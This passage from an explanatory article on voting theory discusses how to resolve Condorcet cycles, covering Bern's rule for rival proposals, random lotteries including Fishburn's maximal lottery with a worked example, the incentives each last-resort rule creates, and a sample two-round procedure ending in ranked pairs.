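Bern's law also covers votes with several people's proposals. If more than two versions beat the existing law, the Canton of Bern enacts the one that wins the most contests against the others. If versions tie, as three versions in a cycle would, the one with the most votes across all these contests wins. On Dodgson's 11 ballots, X would have 10 votes, Y 11 and Z 12, so this rule would choose Z, whereas ranked pairs and the Schulze method tie.

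When every voter ranks every version, the total is the same as a Borda count, so supporters of one version could help it by nominating copies. This had not become a practical problem by 2013, because voters in Bern had never faced more than one people's proposal at a time. The law shows that a legislature can provide for a cycle in one sentence.

### Drawing lots

A lottery is quick, and nobody can accuse the organisation of favouring a candidate. During the Python debate, one developer preferred a single vote even if a random draw had to settle a six-way tie. The steering council model that won the vote also uses a random choice when candidates tie for a seat and don't agree among themselves who should take it.

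The simplest lotteries use little of the information on the ballots. One gives each member of the Smith set an equal chance of winning, whether its defeats were narrow or heavy. Another draws one ballot at random and elects its first choice. This method uses none of the lower rankings, but it gives voters no reason to lie about their favourite.

Maximal lotteries, which the mathematician Peter Fishburn studied in 1984, use all the margins. Write m(x, y) for the margin of x over y, which is negative if x loses, and p(x) for the chance that the lottery elects x. The lottery is maximal if, for every candidate y,

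Σ p(x) × m(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all the candidates x. In words, if we compare the randomly drawn winner with any particular candidate, the drawn winner does at least as well on average. A candidate can still beat some of the possible winners, but no candidate has the advantage over the draw as a whole.

Finding a maximal lottery is the same calculation as finding the best way to play a game like rock, paper, scissors, in which each player picks a candidate and the prize is the winning candidate's margin over the other. John von Neumann's theorem about such games guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate wins with certainty.

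In a cycle of three, each candidate's chance is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two. On the 11 ballots, X beats Y by 1, Y beats Z by 1 and Z beats X by 3, so X has a chance of 1/5, Y of 3/5 and Z of 1/5. We can check this for each candidate:

- Against X, the draw gains 3 with probability 1/5 (when it picks Z) and loses 1 with probability 3/5 (when it picks Y), which averages zero.
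- Against Y, it gains 1 with probability 1/5 (X) and loses 1 with probability 1/5 (Z), which also averages zero.
- Against Z, it gains 1 with probability 3/5 (Y) and loses 3 with probability 1/5 (X), which averages zero again.

Z's victory over X is the largest, but it also leaves Y in a strong position. It makes X a poor choice, and X is the only candidate who beats Y.

On the 45 ballots, the maximal lottery gives chances only to A, C and E, the three candidates whom the completion rules elect:

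| Lottery | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances in the Smith set | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| First choice on a random ballot | 22% | 18% | 27% | 16% | 18% |
| Maximal lottery | 27% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 64% |

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig, 2016) gives a strong argument for this lottery. It proves that, given some technical conditions, the lottery is the only rule that satisfies two requirements. The first is that if two groups of voters would separately choose the same lottery, they should also choose it when they vote together. The second is a strict form of independence of clones, under which adding a copy of one candidate does not change the other candidates' chances.

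The argument is most persuasive before the draw. If the lottery picks C, the 26 people who prefer A can fairly say that chance has overruled them, and knowing that C had only one chance in eleven will do little to console them. Members may also want to draw again if they dislike the result. A lottery is harder to defend for a decision that will last 20 years than for one an organisation makes often, such as where to hold its monthly dinner, because luck evens out over time.

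### Who gains if nothing changes

The last resort also determines who benefits from keeping a cycle going. If the 45 voters never change their ballots, the results are as follows:

| Last resort | Result | Who has least reason to compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rounds | no winner | people who like the existing arrangement |
| Ranked pairs | A | A's supporters |
| Schulze method | E | E's supporters |
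| Casting vote | whoever the holder prefers | supporters of the holder's favourite |
| No decision | no winner | people who like the existing arrangement |
| Maximal lottery | probably E | E's supporters, though less than under Schulze |

No last resort avoids this problem entirely, but an organisation can choose which incentive it minds least. If it has to reach a decision, it should mainly avoid rewarding people who want to prevent one, which rules out the two choices that produce no winner. A completion rule seems better than a casting vote because it gives nobody discretion. For an important decision, it also seems better than a lottery because members can check the reasons for the result.

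### A sample procedure

The following rules allow one revote and then use ranked pairs:

1. Before nominations open, the organisation adopts all these rules and fixes the dates of both votes.
2. The first ballot lists the candidates and "no decision". If one option beats all the others, it wins.
3. Otherwise, the officials publish the head-to-head counts and the members debate for a week. Candidates may withdraw, and any ten members may add a compromise. Nobody can remove a candidate who wants to stay.
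4. The members vote again. Anyone who does not send a new ballot keeps their old one, with any new candidate in last place. If one option beats all the others, it wins.
5. Otherwise, the officials remove every candidate who does not beat "no decision" and apply ranked pairs, measured by margins, to the rest. A randomly drawn ballot puts equal victories in order. If no candidate is left, the organisation makes no decision.
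6. There is no third vote.

Keeping old ballots solves the problem that worried Stufft, since contented voters can ignore the second vote without losing their say. It also prevents a chance change in turnout from ending the cycle. However, officials must be able to match each ballot to a member, which weakens secrecy. Python's developers insisted on secret ballots, so they could not easily have used this rule. An organisation with the same requirement would have to collect new ballots from everyone and accept that turnout might decide the result.

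On the 45 ballots, the rules elect A if nobody changes their ballot, assuming that every candidate beats "no decision". But the seven people who voted DCEBA rank A last, and they now know that a second failure would elect A. If just two of them move E above C, E becomes the Condorcet winner. The five who voted ADECB could cancel that by moving C above E, which would restore the cycle and elect A. But if all seven DCEBA voters had moved E up, E would still beat C by 23 to 22 after the five responded. Some voters may therefore change their rankings for tactical reasons, so a Condorcet winner in the second vote is weaker evidence of a settled preference than one in the first.

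Dodgson objected that an elector could appeal because a majority preferred some rival to the winner. Under this procedure, the 25 voters who prefer B to A know before the second vote that A will win if nothing changes. They are a majority, so they can elect B by all ranking B first. If they don't, it may be because some prefer another candidate or would rather risk A winning. They may also have failed to coordinate, which is hard with a secret ballot, but they had the chance to elect B before the rule overrode their preference.

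A faction that likes the existing arrangement gains little from prolonging a cycle, because step 5 still produces a winner. To prevent a decision, it needs enough votes for "no decision" to beat or tie every candidate. A large enough faction could still bury one strong rival below "no decision", as upstart's supporters could have done on Debian's Technical Committee.

The procedure works less well against ordinary burying. In the 100-voter example, where A's supporters bury B, the other voters would have a week to respond. If everyone votes as before, ranked pairs elects A, so the tactic succeeds. An organisation that expects this could use a Condorcet-Hare rule in step 5, which would elect B in that example but C on the 45 ballots.

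A small committee can shorten the week to an hour and hold both votes in one meeting. Such a committee will need the random ballot in step 5 more often, since its cycles usually end in ties. Members who dislike leaving the result to chance could give the casting vote to someone outside the committee, as long as they choose that person before anyone votes.
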